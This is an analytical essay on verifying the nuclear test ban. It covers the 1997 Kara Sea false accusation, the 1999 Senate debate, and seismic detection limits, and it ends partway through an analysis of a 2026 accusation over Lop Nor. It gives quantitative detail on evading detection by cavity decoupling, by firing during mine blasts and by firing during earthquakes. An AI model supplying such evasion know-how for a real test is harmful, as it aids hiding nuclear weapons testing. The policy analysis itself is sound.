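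| Days a year with test-like activity | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a test | If the activity counts twice | After adding the location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 30 | 75% | 99% | 0.3% |
| 37 | 10 | 50% | 91% | 0.1% |
| 91 | 4 | 29% | 62% | 0.04% |

The last column assumes that an earthquake was 1,000 times more likely than a test at the site to produce the measured location. The true ratio is probably higher, since NORSAR put its location error at about 10 km and the event was more than ten times that distance from the site.

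Before anyone knew the location, an analyst could reasonably have put the probability of a test between about 30% and 75%, which justified an urgent investigation. The lower end seems more realistic, because press reports described unusual activity at the site over several months. Activity on 14 August had also worried the Air Force enough that it sent an aircraft downwind to look for radiation. The aircraft found none, and NORSAR's list has no tremor that day, so the same kind of activity had just taken place without any sign of a test.

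The activity can also influence how analysts read the seismic waves. An assistant to the Secretary of Defense told Smith that the activity had left the intelligence agencies "leaning forward and spring-loaded". If analysts call an ambiguous signal explosive partly because of the satellite photographs, a policymaker who then treats the photographs as further evidence counts them twice. In the middle row of the table, this raises the probability from 50% to 91%.

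Nobody outside the agencies can be sure this happened, but the published seismic evidence for an explosion was weak enough to suggest it did. A Pentagon official told the Washington Times that the waves were "very sharp", but Sykes dismissed this because earthquakes can also produce sharp waves. The newspaper also cited a depth of zero as inconsistent with an earthquake, but seismologists had set the depth to zero for the calculation, as they commonly do when no station is close enough to measure it.

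The event's location at sea should have ended the suspicion that it was a test. Preparing a shaft at the test site does not make an explosion 100 km offshore more likely, so the activity on land was almost irrelevant. But the CIA's specialists had discarded stations, which made the location so uncertain that they could not rule out the test site. Van der Vink and colleagues blamed the error more on this method than on bad luck, and the first automatic location, available within an hour, supports their view.

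### Why it took 80 days to withdraw

Sykes argued that once an allegation of secret testing reaches high officials, they find it hard to say it was false. In early September the CIA's committee accepted that the event had happened at sea and had no link with the test site. Yet in mid-October Robert Bell, the National Security Council's director for defense programs, told Smith that the government's technical assessment was still that the event was "more likely than not explosive in nature". Either he had not heard of the committee's finding or he did not accept it.

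The CIA also wanted positive evidence of an earthquake before withdrawing the accusation, although a quick reading of partial data had been enough to make it. Such evidence was scarce because the area had few recorded earthquakes for comparison, which was also why the tremor had seemed suspicious in the first place.

Sykes reports that as the offshore location became clear, some people proposed new ways Russia might have cheated. It could have set off a small bomb at the test site just after the earthquake, or buried two bombs in the seabed and used the second to imitate an aftershock. These theories fit the seismic records better than the original accusation did, but each required an elaborate operation that nobody had observed, so they should have started with much lower prior odds.

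The public correction was slow as well. The director of the prototype IDC planned to tell a scientific meeting in September that the event was most likely an earthquake, but Defense Department officials objected and the talk did not take place. The official who withdrew it said the problem was timing, not censorship. Sykes suspected that the leakers wanted to discredit the test ban before the Senate considered it, but he offered no direct evidence of their motive.

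The CIA said in its defence that it had responded as quickly as policymakers expected for any possible nuclear test. That is a fair point about the first alert, but it doesn't explain the eleven weeks that followed.

A White House official told Smith that the affair showed why the treaty was needed, since it provides for inspections. An inspection would have helped less than the official implied. Keeny noted in *Aftershocks From the Novaya Zemlya Earthquake* that inspectors could have searched only up to 1,000 square kilometres around the event, all of it under the sea. They would have had no right to visit the test site, where the suspicious activity was.

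### Earlier false alarms

Tremors near Novaya Zemlya had caused suspicion before the one in 1997. Sykes counted five small earthquakes there since 1986 and found that Defense Department officials had called four of them suspicious or problematic. The exception seems to have been the one in June 1995.

| Date | mb | Why it attracted attention | Sykes's grounds for calling it an earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|
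| 1 August 1986 | 4.3 | Location could have been on land, during a Soviet testing moratorium | Depth of 24 km |
| 31 December 1992 | 2.7 | Pentagon research agency paid several firms to study it | P/S ratio |
| 13 June 1995 | 3.5 | Location could have been on land | P/S ratio |
| 13 January 1996 | 2.4 | Press reports of a test, citing activity at the site | P/S ratio; more than 200 km from the site |
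| 16 August 1997 | 3.5 | Activity at the site; alert with the wrong location | Location, P/S ratio and aftershock |

The 1986 event took three years to resolve. Marshall, Stewart and Lilwall resolved it in *The seismic disturbance on 1986 August 1 near Novaya Zemlya* by using distant stations, after attempts with only regional stations had failed. The smaller events of 1995 and 1997 are less certain, because NORSAR did not accept the P/S ratio as proof for either.

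If all five were earthquakes, the false alarm rate was 80%. NORSAR later listed a sixth tremor, from February 1995, which would lower the rate to 67%. Even if officials would have suspected every real test, their suspicion had a likelihood ratio of only 1.25 to 1.5 (1 ÷ 0.80 or 1 ÷ 0.67), so it was almost no evidence of a test. Six events are too few for a precise rate, and "suspicious or problematic" covers anything from an open question to an accusation, but the false alarm rate was clearly high.

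Two of these events were suspected of being tests even though they happened in midwinter and the dates of past tests were easy to find. Because of the Arctic winter, the Soviet Union carried out 40 of its 42 underground tests at Novaya Zemlya between 27 July and 7 November. The rest of the year contains 72% of the days but only 5% of the tests, so a tremor's occurrence in December or January should have lowered the odds that it was a test by a factor of about 15.

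Bernstein, Baldwin and colleagues (2009), in *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors*, list three documented cases of earthquakes misidentified as nuclear explosions. Two are the Novaya Zemlya events of January 1996 and August 1997 (the paper gives the year as 1996 for both). The third, a Pakistani case of 28 April 1991, is presumably the earthquake in Earthquake Track's *4.6 Magnitude Earthquake 0.0 km from Ahmadpur Siāl, Punjab, Pakistan* (1991), which had an estimated depth of 25 km, far deeper than any borehole.

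More sensitive instruments will detect more coincidences of this kind. If test-like activity is visible on 37 days a year and the area has one detectable tremor every two years, the two will coincide about once in 20 years. Lowering the detection threshold by one magnitude unit would reveal ten times as many tremors, and the two would then coincide about every two years. Nevada has many more small earthquakes than Novaya Zemlya. According to van der Vink and colleagues, seismographs recorded four earthquakes at the Nevada test site on the day of the second American subcritical experiment in 1997.

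## The 1999 Senate dispute over small and muffled tests

Two years after the Kara Sea accusation, the United States Senate debated whether to ratify the CTBT. On monitoring, senators worried about the opposite error, a real test that nobody would detect. Ratification needed a two-thirds majority, or 67 votes if all 100 senators took part. The vote on 13 October 1999 was 48 for and 51 against, with one senator answering "present".

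### What the treaty had to catch

Jon Kyl, a Republican from Arizona, opened the case against the treaty on 8 October. According to the Congressional Record (1999), he said that effective verification required "high confidence that militarily significant cheating will be detected in a timely manner". He considered a test militarily significant if it helped a state maintain its weapons or develop better ones. American tests of 1 to 10 kilotons had generally been large enough to prove a new design, and other states might learn enough from smaller ones. Kyl said the United States could not confidently detect and identify tests of a kiloton or less.

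The treaty bans explosions of any size, so he also raised hydronuclear tests, which can release less nuclear energy than four pounds of ordinary explosive. He thought them useful to weapon designers and almost impossible to detect. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, so a government could argue that such tests were legal. James Woolsey, Clinton's first CIA director, had told the Senate that verifying a zero-yield ban from afar was close to impossible. Kudrik (1999) reported for Bellona that the CIA had just concluded it could not monitor low-level Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance.

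Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, went further that day. He put the limit of American detection at "a few kilotons" in the Congressional Record and predicted that other nations would most likely violate the treaty undetected. He also recalled that President Eisenhower had insisted on permitting tests below magnitude 4.75. In hard rock, that would have allowed yields of up to roughly 2 to 5 kilotons.

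Kyl argued in his speech that American agencies could not confidently detect small tests, and then cited press reports that Russia and China had each conducted one in the previous few months. If the agencies' evidence was as weak as he said, those reports could have been false alarms, a possibility he did not address.

Supporters conceded much of the technical case. Harry Reid, a Democrat from Nevada, acknowledged in the Congressional Record for 12 October that very low-yield tests and larger muffled ones "might not be detected with confidence". Arlen Specter, a Republican who backed the treaty, said in the Record that monitoring was reasonably effective but missed some low-yield tests. He judged the treaty by whether it would make the country safer, and he considered the risk of a missed test small compared with the risk of an arms race between India and Pakistan.

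The two sides also drew different conclusions from the testimony of George Tenet, the CIA's director. He had said that a state could build a simple bomb without testing, and that tests became critical only for more advanced designs. Kyl concluded that the treaty would not stop North Korea or Iran from getting a bomb. Reid agreed that states could build crude weapons without testing, but thought these would not upset the balance of deterrence.

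A week before the vote, the American Geophysical Union and the Seismological Society of America joined the debate. In the union's *AGU and SSA to announce position statement on monitoring compliance* (1999), they expected the completed network to detect all events of about magnitude 4 or more, which they equated with about 1 kiloton. They thought only states with long testing experience could muffle a test, and only up to a few kilotons. They added that no state could rely on hiding a whole programme of tests, even small ones.

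That last point is the supporters' best argument. If each test has a 30% chance of exposure, a state has a 70% chance of hiding one test but only a 12% chance of hiding all six in a series (0.7⁶). The chances also multiply within a single test, because the state has to hide the tremor, the radioactive gas and the digging, and keep everyone involved from talking.

The calculation assumes that each test carries an independent risk of detection. Six tests in the same well-chosen place do not, because whatever hides the first will probably hide the others. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) reports that Western seismologists missed 26 nuclear explosions at Semipalatinsk, the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, most of them below a kiloton. The seismologists were relying on distant stations, much less well placed than those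 of the IMS, and found the explosions only after the Soviet Union broke up and records from nearer stations became available.

### Warheads, hearings and the calendar

Many opponents cared more about the condition of American warheads than about monitoring. Six former defense secretaries told Majority Leader Trent Lott in a letter that confidence in the stockpile would "inevitably decline" without tests. Helms said that one-third of the weapon designs fielded since 1958 had needed further nuclear tests to resolve problems. The Clinton administration planned to replace testing with the Stockpile Stewardship Program, a set of computer simulations and laboratory experiments, but its main tools were years from completion.

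Bob Smith of New Hampshire called the treaty unverifiable, but in the Congressional Record for 12 October he named the reliability of the arsenal as his most serious concern and the treaty's "linchpin". He said senators should vote for the treaty if they believed the stewardship program could keep the weapons reliable forever, and against it if they did not. The directors of the three weapons laboratories said in a joint statement that they were confident in the program if the government fully supported it. Senators on both sides quoted the directors, some stressing their confidence and others the condition attached to it.

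The two objections were connected. Smith argued that the American advantage would shrink if rivals could test in secret while the United States could not test at all. An undetected one-kiloton test would therefore worry a senator who doubted the stockpile much more than one who trusted it.

The parties also argued over procedure. The Senate had agreed to 14 hours of debate. The Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, complained in the Congressional Record for 13 October that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had received 23 days of committee hearings and nine days on the floor. Republicans answered that the test ban treaty had been before the Senate for two years and that Clinton had repeatedly demanded a vote.

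*Key Senators Seek Agreement to Put Off CTBT Ratification Vote* (Dannheisser, 1999) reported that by 8 October both sides expected the treaty to fail, and that Clinton had joined the senators who wanted a delay. Helms offered one if Clinton would ask in writing to withdraw the treaty and agree that the Senate would not consider it again during his presidency, but Clinton refused. Specter suggested voting just after the 2000 election, explaining that Lott did not want the treaty to become an issue in it.

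The last attempt at a compromise failed on the day of the vote. According to International Information Programs' *Senate Moves Toward Rejection of Treaty* (1999), even opponents such as John Warner had tried to avoid a vote because of how other nations would interpret a rejection. The Senate then voted 55 to 45, along party lines, to return to the treaty.

No one can say how many votes the monitoring argument decided, since most opponents gave several reasons and party loyalty was strong. Warner, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, seemed to set a very high threshold for ratifying any treaty, asking whether the Senate should accept one affecting national security unless the case for it was "beyond a reasonable doubt". Afterwards many opponents said they still supported the American moratorium on testing (International Information Programs, *Republicans Want Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*,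 1999).

### How a cavity muffles an explosion

Much of the dispute over monitoring concerned decoupling. In an ordinary underground test, the bomb is packed tightly in rock, and the explosion melts and crushes the surrounding rock and sends out strong seismic waves. If the bomb hangs in a large enough cavity, most of the energy goes into raising the pressure of the gas inside. The explosion is fully decoupled if the pressure never permanently deforms the cavity walls. The decoupling factor is how many times weaker the seismic signal becomes.

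The United States measured a muffling factor of about 70 in 1966, when it exploded a 0.38-kiloton device in a salt dome, inside a cavity left by a much larger nuclear explosion. The National Academy of Sciences calculated that a muffled 1-kiloton test about a kilometre deep in salt would need a cavity with a radius of about 25 metres, a volume of some 65,000 cubic metres. The cavity walls would have to hold gas at about 150 atmospheres without leaking.

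At a given depth, the cavity volume needed for full decoupling grows in proportion to the yield, so a 10-kiloton test would need a cavity of about 650,000 cubic metres, with a radius of 54 metres. In 1976 the Soviet Union exploded 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity with a radius of 37 metres. That was large enough to fully decouple only about 3 kilotons, and the decoupling factor fell to about 15. Stations as far away as Canada detected the event, which had a magnitude of about 4.1, and news reports at the time said that analysts had promptly identified it as a muffled nuclear test.

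Estimates for hard rock are lower, at about 20 to 40, and nobody has tested them with a nuclear explosion. Chemical explosions have typically given factors of 10 to 30. Hard rock also contains cracks through which radioactive gas could escape.

These factors convert easily into magnitudes. The Academy gives three formulas for explosions packed into hard rock, with the yield Y in kilotons:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(Y), from tests at Semipalatinsk

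magnitude = 4.25 + 0.75 × log₁₀(Y), from tests at northern Novaya Zemlya

magnitude = 4.4 + log₁₀(Y), for small explosions at a fixed depth

For 1 kiloton the logarithm is zero, so an ordinary test of that size has a magnitude between 4.25 and 4.45. Weakening the signal by a factor of D lowers the magnitude by log₁₀(D), which is 1.85 when D is 70.

| How a 1-kiloton test takes place | Decoupling factor | Drop in magnitude | Resulting magnitude |
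|---|---|---|---|
| Packed into hard rock | 1 | 0 | 4.25–4.45 |
| Cavity in hard rock, low estimate | 20 | 1.30 | 2.95–3.15 |
| Cavity in hard rock, high estimate | 40 | 1.60 | 2.65–2.85 |
| Cavity in salt, as in 1966 | 70 | 1.85 | 2.40–2.60 |

Kyl used a shortcut, dividing the yield by 70 to show that a muffled 1,000-ton test would look like an unmuffled 14-ton test. His figure is right if the signal is proportional to the yield, as in the third formula, which gives a magnitude of 2.55 for 14 tons. The other two formulas are less suitable for this comparison because they account for testers burying larger bombs deeper.

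His claim that decoupling was "technologically simple" was weaker. The Academy listed ten things a cheat would have to get right, including finding suitable rock in a remote area, hiding the material dug out, predicting the signal, and keeping the explosion from being larger than planned. A test with twice the intended yield would overload the cavity and might be detected. Secret testers also could not use some of the methods that keep gas from escaping after an ordinary test.

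Multiplying a detection limit of 100 tons by 70 suggests that a state could hide 7 kilotons. The Academy rejected that figure as implausible because a state would face so many obstacles, and concluded that it could not reliably hide more than 1 or 2 kilotons. That limit is a judgement about how many of these obstacles a state could overcome at once, so it is less precise than it may seem. But it is close to what Kyl had said. Both he and the treaty's scientific defenders thought that tests of around a kiloton might escape detection, and they disagreed mainly about how much such a test mattered.

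### More earthquakes at every step down

Kyl's definition of effective verification requires a high probability of detection but sets no limit on false alarms, so a network that reported every tremor as a nuclear test would satisfy it.

Any attempt to detect smaller tests runs into the rule that earthquakes become about ten times as common with each unit down the magnitude scale. The Academy's counts roughly fit the rule, with somewhat more than 7,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more and about 60,000 of magnitude 3 or more. As a formula, starting from the larger count:

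earthquakes a year at magnitude M or above = 60,000 × 10^(3 − M)

Muffling a test by a factor of 70 lowers its magnitude by 1.85, and there are 10^1.85, or about 70, times as many earthquakes at the lower magnitude. For a monitor who wants to keep detecting the same test, the number of innocent events therefore rises in proportion to the decoupling factor.

The next table uses the middle of each magnitude range and the imaginary treaty detector introduced at the start, which flags 99% of tests and 1% of innocent events. The last column assumes one secret test a year.

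| Smallest test to detect | Magnitude | Earthquakes a year | False alarms a year | Probability that a flagged event is a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's limit | 4.75 | 1,100 | 11 | 8% |
| 1 kiloton, not muffled | 4.35 | 2,700 | 27 | 4% |
| 1 kiloton, muffled 20 times | 3.05 | 53,000 | 530 | 0.2% |
| 1 kiloton, muffled 40 times | 2.75 | 107,000 | 1,070 | 0.1% |
| 1 kiloton, muffled 70 times | 2.5 | 190,000 | 1,900 | 0.05% |

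To keep false alarms at 27 in the last row, the monitor would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.014%. Someone who shared Helms's suspicions might assume 20 secret tests a year instead of one. If all of them were muffled by a factor of 70, a flagged event would still have only a 1% chance of being a test.

Assuming a constant false alarm rate is also optimistic, because the evidence tends to get worse at lower magnitudes, where there are more events. The mb:Ms test usually fails much below magnitude 4. P/S ratios had worked down to magnitude 3 in many regions by 2002, but only with good records and enough earlier events nearby for comparison.

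Mine blasts add to the problem. The Academy estimated that at most a few chemical explosions a year reach magnitude 4, while a few hundred reach magnitude 3 and many thousands are smaller. Even if analysts could identify every earthquake without error, if 300 blasts of magnitude 3 or more remained alongside one secret test, each event would have about a 0.3% chance of being the test. Analysts can rule out most mine blasts because mines fire many small charges in sequence, a pattern they can recognise in recordings from nearby stations, but a large single charge lacks this pattern.

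For the smallest tests, the numbers support the opponents. A nuclear release equal to four pounds of explosive would have a magnitude of about −1.3. If the tenfold rule held that far down, there would be more than a billion earthquakes a year at least as large, or about 40 every second. No seismic network could search that many for a hydronuclear test, so seismology cannot verify a ban that is literally zero-yield.

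The task is usually easier than the global counts suggest. About 70% of earthquakes occur under the ocean, where the hydroacoustic test rules many of them out as explosions. Governments care most about a few countries, and much of Russia has almost no earthquakes. Tremors near Novaya Zemlya, for example, are rare enough for a monitor to examine each closely.

Iran is a harder case. The Academy noted that continuous data from the auxiliary stations would lower the detection threshold there from about magnitude 3.25 to 2.75. This would reduce the smallest detectable test in hard rock from about 60 tons to 20, but it would also roughly triple the number of earthquakes to examine.

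In Kyl's opening speech and Reid's admission of the treaty's gaps, both men treated verification as a question of which tests might escape detection. Neither speech mentions that a more sensitive network would also produce more suspicious events, though the debate ran for many hours and another senator may have raised the point. The seismologists' statement leaves it out too, even though one of its drafters, Gregory van der Vink, had published an article on the Kara Sea false accusation the year before.

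The omission suited both sides. Opponents could have used the large number of innocent events as another reason to call the treaty unverifiable, but this would also have cast doubt on the alleged Russian and Chinese tests they were citing. Supporters were trying to show that the network was sensitive, and had little reason to dwell on the additional innocent events that a sensitive network would detect.

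In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences considered whether small unidentified events near the detection threshold would prompt so many demands for inspections that the system would be overwhelmed. It concluded that governments would rarely request an inspection without strong evidence, because inspections are expensive and the treaty penalises frivolous requests. This argument is convincing for formal inspections, but it does not cover accusations made through diplomats or newspapers, as in the Kara Sea case, where the accuser spends and risks much less.

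The Academy also reported that only one or two events a year had needed special study while the prototype data centre was operating. The seismologist Lynn Sykes counted 72 questionable events since 1960, or fewer than two a year, in the American Geophysical Union's *Great Progress Made by Seismologists in Identifying Violations*. He concluded that seismologists could now identify virtually all events that might be militarily significant tests.

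These rates are reassuring, but they depend on the magnitude threshold. The prototype centre listed about 50 events a day, or 18,000 a year, roughly the number of earthquakes of magnitude 3.5 or more. If the number of difficult cases rose in proportion to the number of earthquakes, full coverage down to magnitude 2.5 would produce 10 to 20 such cases a year. Seismologists could probably study that many, but governments would have to wait for the results each time.

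### Detection limits since the vote

The Academy's 2002 report estimated greater sensitivity than the seismologists had in 1999. For most of Europe, Asia and North Africa, it projected that the completed primary network would detect explosions in hard rock of only 30 to 60 tons. The designers had aimed for about 1 kiloton. The improvement came mainly from regional waves, which are stronger near the source than the waves that reach distant stations. But these limits are for detection at three or more stations, which is enough to locate an event but not always enough to identify it.

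The CTBTO now gives a more cautious figure of about 500 tonnes. In hard rock, that corresponds to a magnitude of 4.0 to 4.2, close to the magnitude 4 that the two scientific societies expected in 1999. The CTBTO's figure is higher than the Academy's 30 to 60 tons partly because the CTBTO answers to every government and needs a limit it can defend almost anywhere, while the Academy was mapping the regions with the best coverage.

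A critic could multiply 500 tonnes by 70 and conclude that a state might hide a 35-kiloton explosion. The cavity would need a radius of about 80 metres, more than twice that of the Soviet cavity of 1976, and would have to stay secret and airtight. With a hard-rock factor of 20 to 40, the same calculation gives 10 to 20 kilotons. Both results assume that a factor measured in small explosions holds for large ones, but the factor can fall quickly when a cavity is too small, as the Soviet test showed.

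A second review, the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), judged that better monitoring had made secret testing harder still. Apart from tests below the detection limit, it found only two evasion methods worth serious discussion: decoupling and hiding a test among mine blasts. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), the review concluded that the United States was better able to monitor secret tests "than at any time in the past".

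Miners fire their charges in sequence, which limits the size of the nuclear test a mine blast can hide. The Academy calculated in 2002 that an ordinary blast could hide a test of at most about 10% of its own total yield, so a mine would have to use about 1,000 tons of explosive to hide a 100-ton test. Hiding a one-kiloton test would mean also muffling it in a cavity, with all the difficulties of decoupling.

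The 2012 review also observed that Russia and China had modernised their arsenals during the moratorium. This weakens Kyl's claim that small tests matter a great deal, since both countries seem to have modernised without them. But someone who suspects that they tested secretly will read the modernisation as a sign of cheating, so it cannot settle the dispute.

Monitors can do much better near known test sites. NORSAR developed a method called threshold monitoring, which adds together the records of several stations after shifting each one by the time seismic waves take to arrive from the site. This gives the size of the largest event that could have occurred there at any moment without standing out. For Novaya Zemlya, this upper limit was below magnitude 2.5 most of the time and close to 2 on quiet days, which means less than 10 tons in hard rock. A large earthquake elsewhere raises the limit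 for a while. The method doesn't produce a list of suspicious events, so monitors don't have to investigate large numbers of small ones, but it covers only the sites they are watching.

India's 1998 tests show that a missing signal can be informative. On 13 May, two days after a larger test at the same site, India announced two tests of less than a kiloton. Stations that had recorded strong signals from the larger test detected nothing from the announced ones. The Academy calculated that any signals from them must have been at least 500 times weaker than those of 11 May.

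### Can an earthquake hide a test?

A state might also try to hide a test by setting it off during an earthquake. The Academy thought this impractical in 2002. A tester might wait months for a suitable large earthquake and would then have only minutes to recognise it and fire. Even the largest distant earthquake does not reliably mask the high-frequency waves that nearby stations record from a test.

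Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory have since reopened the question with much smaller earthquakes. Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro-Diaz (2025) scaled down recordings of real explosions in Nevada to imitate smaller ones, inserted them into records from an array of seismometers, and searched for the inserted signals by waveform cross-correlation. The method detected a shallow 1.7-ton explosion 97% of the time against ordinary background noise, but only 37% of the time when waves from an earthquake overlapped with the explosion's.

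The Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025) places the earthquake within 100 seconds of the explosion and about 250 km away. Repeated natural events, such as earthquakes in a swarm, hid one another even more effectively, cutting detection from 92% to 16%. The society suggested that the findings could lead experts to reconsider a 2012 report's conclusion that earthquakes could not hide explosions.

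The explosion in the study, 1.7 tons in hard rock, has a magnitude of between 1.6 and 2.4 depending on the formula, far below the IMS's promised detection level. Decoupling makes the result more relevant, because a test of about 120 tons in a salt cavity would produce a similar signal. The Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Can earthquakes hide underground explosions?* (2025) gives two conditions for an earthquake to hide a test: the explosion must be small enough that only one array could detect it anyway, and no radioactive gas may leak out. A 1-kiloton test set off directly in rock, without a cavity, would not meet the first condition where several stations are nearby.

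A test is very unlikely to overlap with a background seismic event by accident. About 200 such events a year occur within 500 km of North Korea's test site, which implies roughly 50 within 250 km if they are evenly spread. Windows of 100 seconds on either side of each of those 50 would cover about 10,000 seconds a year, or 0.03% of the time. A test at a random moment would be almost as easy to detect as before.

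The new study does weaken the Academy's objection in the case of a tester who waits for an earthquake. Small local earthquakes are far more frequent than large distant ones, so at that rate one would occur about every week. The first waves from 250 km away take more than half a minute to arrive, which leaves about a minute to recognise the earthquake and fire. That is difficult but conceivable for a team that has the bomb in place and has already decided to test. Near Novaya Zemlya, however, the team could expect to wait about two years for a tremor of magnitude 2.5.

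## The 2026 accusation over Lop Nor

In the 1999 Senate debate, Jon Kyl warned that a state could hide a small nuclear test in a cavity. In February 2026 the United States accused China of doing so on 22 June 2020. American officials published a time, a place and a magnitude, which are enough for an outsider to estimate the probability that the event was a test.

### The charge and the replies

Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, made the accusation in a speech in Geneva on 6 February 2026, the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired. He alleged that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, had used decoupling to hide them, and was "preparing for tests with designated yields in the hundreds of tons" (Conference on Disarmament, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026). He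 gave only one date and presented no evidence. The United States had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the test ban, according to Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026).

Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, replied the same day that the IMS had not detected "any event consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" (CTBTO, 2026). On 11 February a Chinese spokesman called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for American testing, which President Trump had announced the previous October. China's ambassador in Vienna cited Floyd's statement in China's defence (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

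Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state and nuclear engineer, gave the details on 17 February in Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New* (2026). A station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 UTC. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. He said it was not consistent with an earthquake or with a mine blast in which charges are fired in sequence.

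In a second statement, Floyd then reported two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). Both were far below the 500 tonnes at which the network can identify an explosion, and it was "not possible to assess the cause of these events with confidence".

The two statements are compatible, but the earlier one, of 6 February, was badly worded. Many people would take "no event consistent with a test" to mean that the network had found nothing suspicious. But the network can identify tests only above 500 tonnes, so the statement would have been the same whether or not China had set off 10 tons that afternoon. It was therefore almost no evidence of innocence, although China used it as such.

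### One station and two tremors

NORSAR examined the signal independently and could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. In a release of 19 February, quoted by Liang, it reported strong P waves compared with S waves, "a feature that can be consistent with explosive sources". It added that earthquakes can produce similar patterns, particularly when only one good station has recorded them. In *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026), NORSAR's head of verification, Ben Dando, said he saw no "really strong conclusive evidence".

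The location is uncertain for the same reason. Yeaw put the event "right near" the test site, but Osugi noted in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) that the CTBTO's coordinates were well over 100 km away. In the Kara Sea case, a similar distance cleared Russia because several stations had fixed the position to within about 10 km. The CTBTO's coordinates do not clear China, because Makanchi is about 720 km from Lop Nor, and at that range an error of 5 degrees in the measured direction of the waves moves the estimated source by 63 km.

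The CTBTO also places the two tremors about 59 km apart. Even if the area had 200 such tremors a year, the chance of an unrelated one following within 12 seconds would be about 1 in 13,000, so the two probably had a common cause. If so, much of the 59 km is likely to be error in the estimated locations.

The common cause is disputed. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) gives two possibilities: an underground explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity, or a pair of earthquakes. The German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) favours the explosion and collapse. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), published in August, describes two clear explosions and says the pattern matches neither natural earthquakes nor typical mine blasts. Two explosions are hard to reconcile with Yeaw's single explosion, and NORSAR did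 not rule out an earthquake. A collapse also fits poorly with full decoupling, which requires the cavity walls to survive the explosion undamaged.

According to SpaceWar, Yeaw later put the yield at 10 tonnes for a nuclear explosion packed into hard rock, or five tonnes of conventional explosive. The three formulas that the National Academy of Sciences used give 5 to 22 tons for magnitude 2.75, so his figure is reasonable. NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tonnes.

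SWP multiplies the 10 tons by a decoupling factor of 20 to 40 and gets 200 to 400 tons. It argues that a yield this large strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. This argument is circular, because it gets a yield of hundreds of tons only by assuming that China muffled the explosion, which is part of what it is supposed to show. Without that assumption, a few tons of ordinary explosive would be enough to produce the signal.

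Satellite images did not help much. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared pictures of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. A test in an existing tunnel might leave no visible change. If eight in ten such tests would leave none, the images lower the odds of a test by only a fifth. The site is also large, and a test could have taken place in another part of it.

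### How many innocent tremors the region produces

*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform* (Kitov, 2026) provides the best public evidence on the base rate. Kitov used waveform cross-correlation, with 76 earlier events as templates, to search IMS records from 21 to 23 June 2020 for events in an area of about 580,000 square kilometres around the test site. The search produced 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June. The IDC's bulletin lists only one event in the area that day, an mb 3.87 earthquake about 80 minutes after the alleged test.

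Analysts have not reviewed these candidates, and in the Sumatra trial they rejected more than half of the new candidates. Kitov was working from news reports that gave only the date, so he did not look for a match at 09:18. He gives no individual magnitudes, but he places the candidates below about mb 4, where the bulletin is incomplete.

Twenty of the 30 candidates fell between 06:00 and 15:00, which Kitov took as a hint that most came from open-pit mines and other industry. If his times are in UTC, as the IDC's are, that is noon to 9 p.m. in Xinjiang's local time, which only loosely matches working hours. But earthquakes occur at any hour, so the ten events in the other 15 hours imply a background of about six in the busy nine. That leaves 14, or roughly half of the total, as probably industrial. The alleged test also took place during working hours, at 3:18 p.m. local time on a Monday.

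These figures imply a yearly rate of events near the test site. A circle with a radius of 150 km around the site seems fair, because it has to include the event in question, and the CTBTO's coordinates for that event are more than 100 km away. The circle covers about an eighth of Kitov's area. Thirty candidates in three days make 3,650 a year, of which the circle's share is about 440. If 44% of those are real, as in the random sample from Sumatra, about 200 remain. This is probably too high, because many candidates came from two active spots near the corners of Kitov's area, far from the test site.

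The regional catalogue gives a lower number. Kitov counts more than 5,000 bulletin events between 2003 and 2025 in a wider area of about 2.7 million square kilometres, or about 217 a year. If a third of them reached mb 4.0, where the catalogue becomes complete, that is 72 events a year. Lowering the threshold by 1.25 units, to magnitude 2.75, multiplies the number by about 18 (10^1.25), to 1,300. The circle covers 1/39 of the wider area, so it should have about 33 such events a year.

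The estimate of 30 to 200 innocent tremors a year is wide, and three days in June may not be typical, but it still shows that tremors of this size are ordinary within 150 km of Lop Nor. The area around Novaya Zemlya, by comparison, has one about every two years.

### A range of answers

The prior odds are the expected number of secret tests divided by the expected number of innocent tremors. According to Waldhauser, China carried out at least 22 underground tests at Lop Nor between 1969 and 1996, or about 0.8 a year. An analyst who thinks China has secretly kept up that pace might assume one test a year, while a sceptic might assume one every ten years. SpaceWar reported that a senior American official told reporters "there have been others", and someone who takes this to mean a regular programme might assume three a year.

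Only tests large enough for Makanchi to record should count. This matters because much of the earlier American suspicion concerned steel chambers in which China sets off small explosions. In *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (Ford 2026), Christopher Ford, who once held DiNanno's post, describes Soviet vessels of this type. They were designed to contain explosions of up to 50 kilograms of TNT equivalent, 1/200 of the 10 tons that Yeaw estimated. China could run dozens of experiments that small without causing a magnitude 2.75 tremor.

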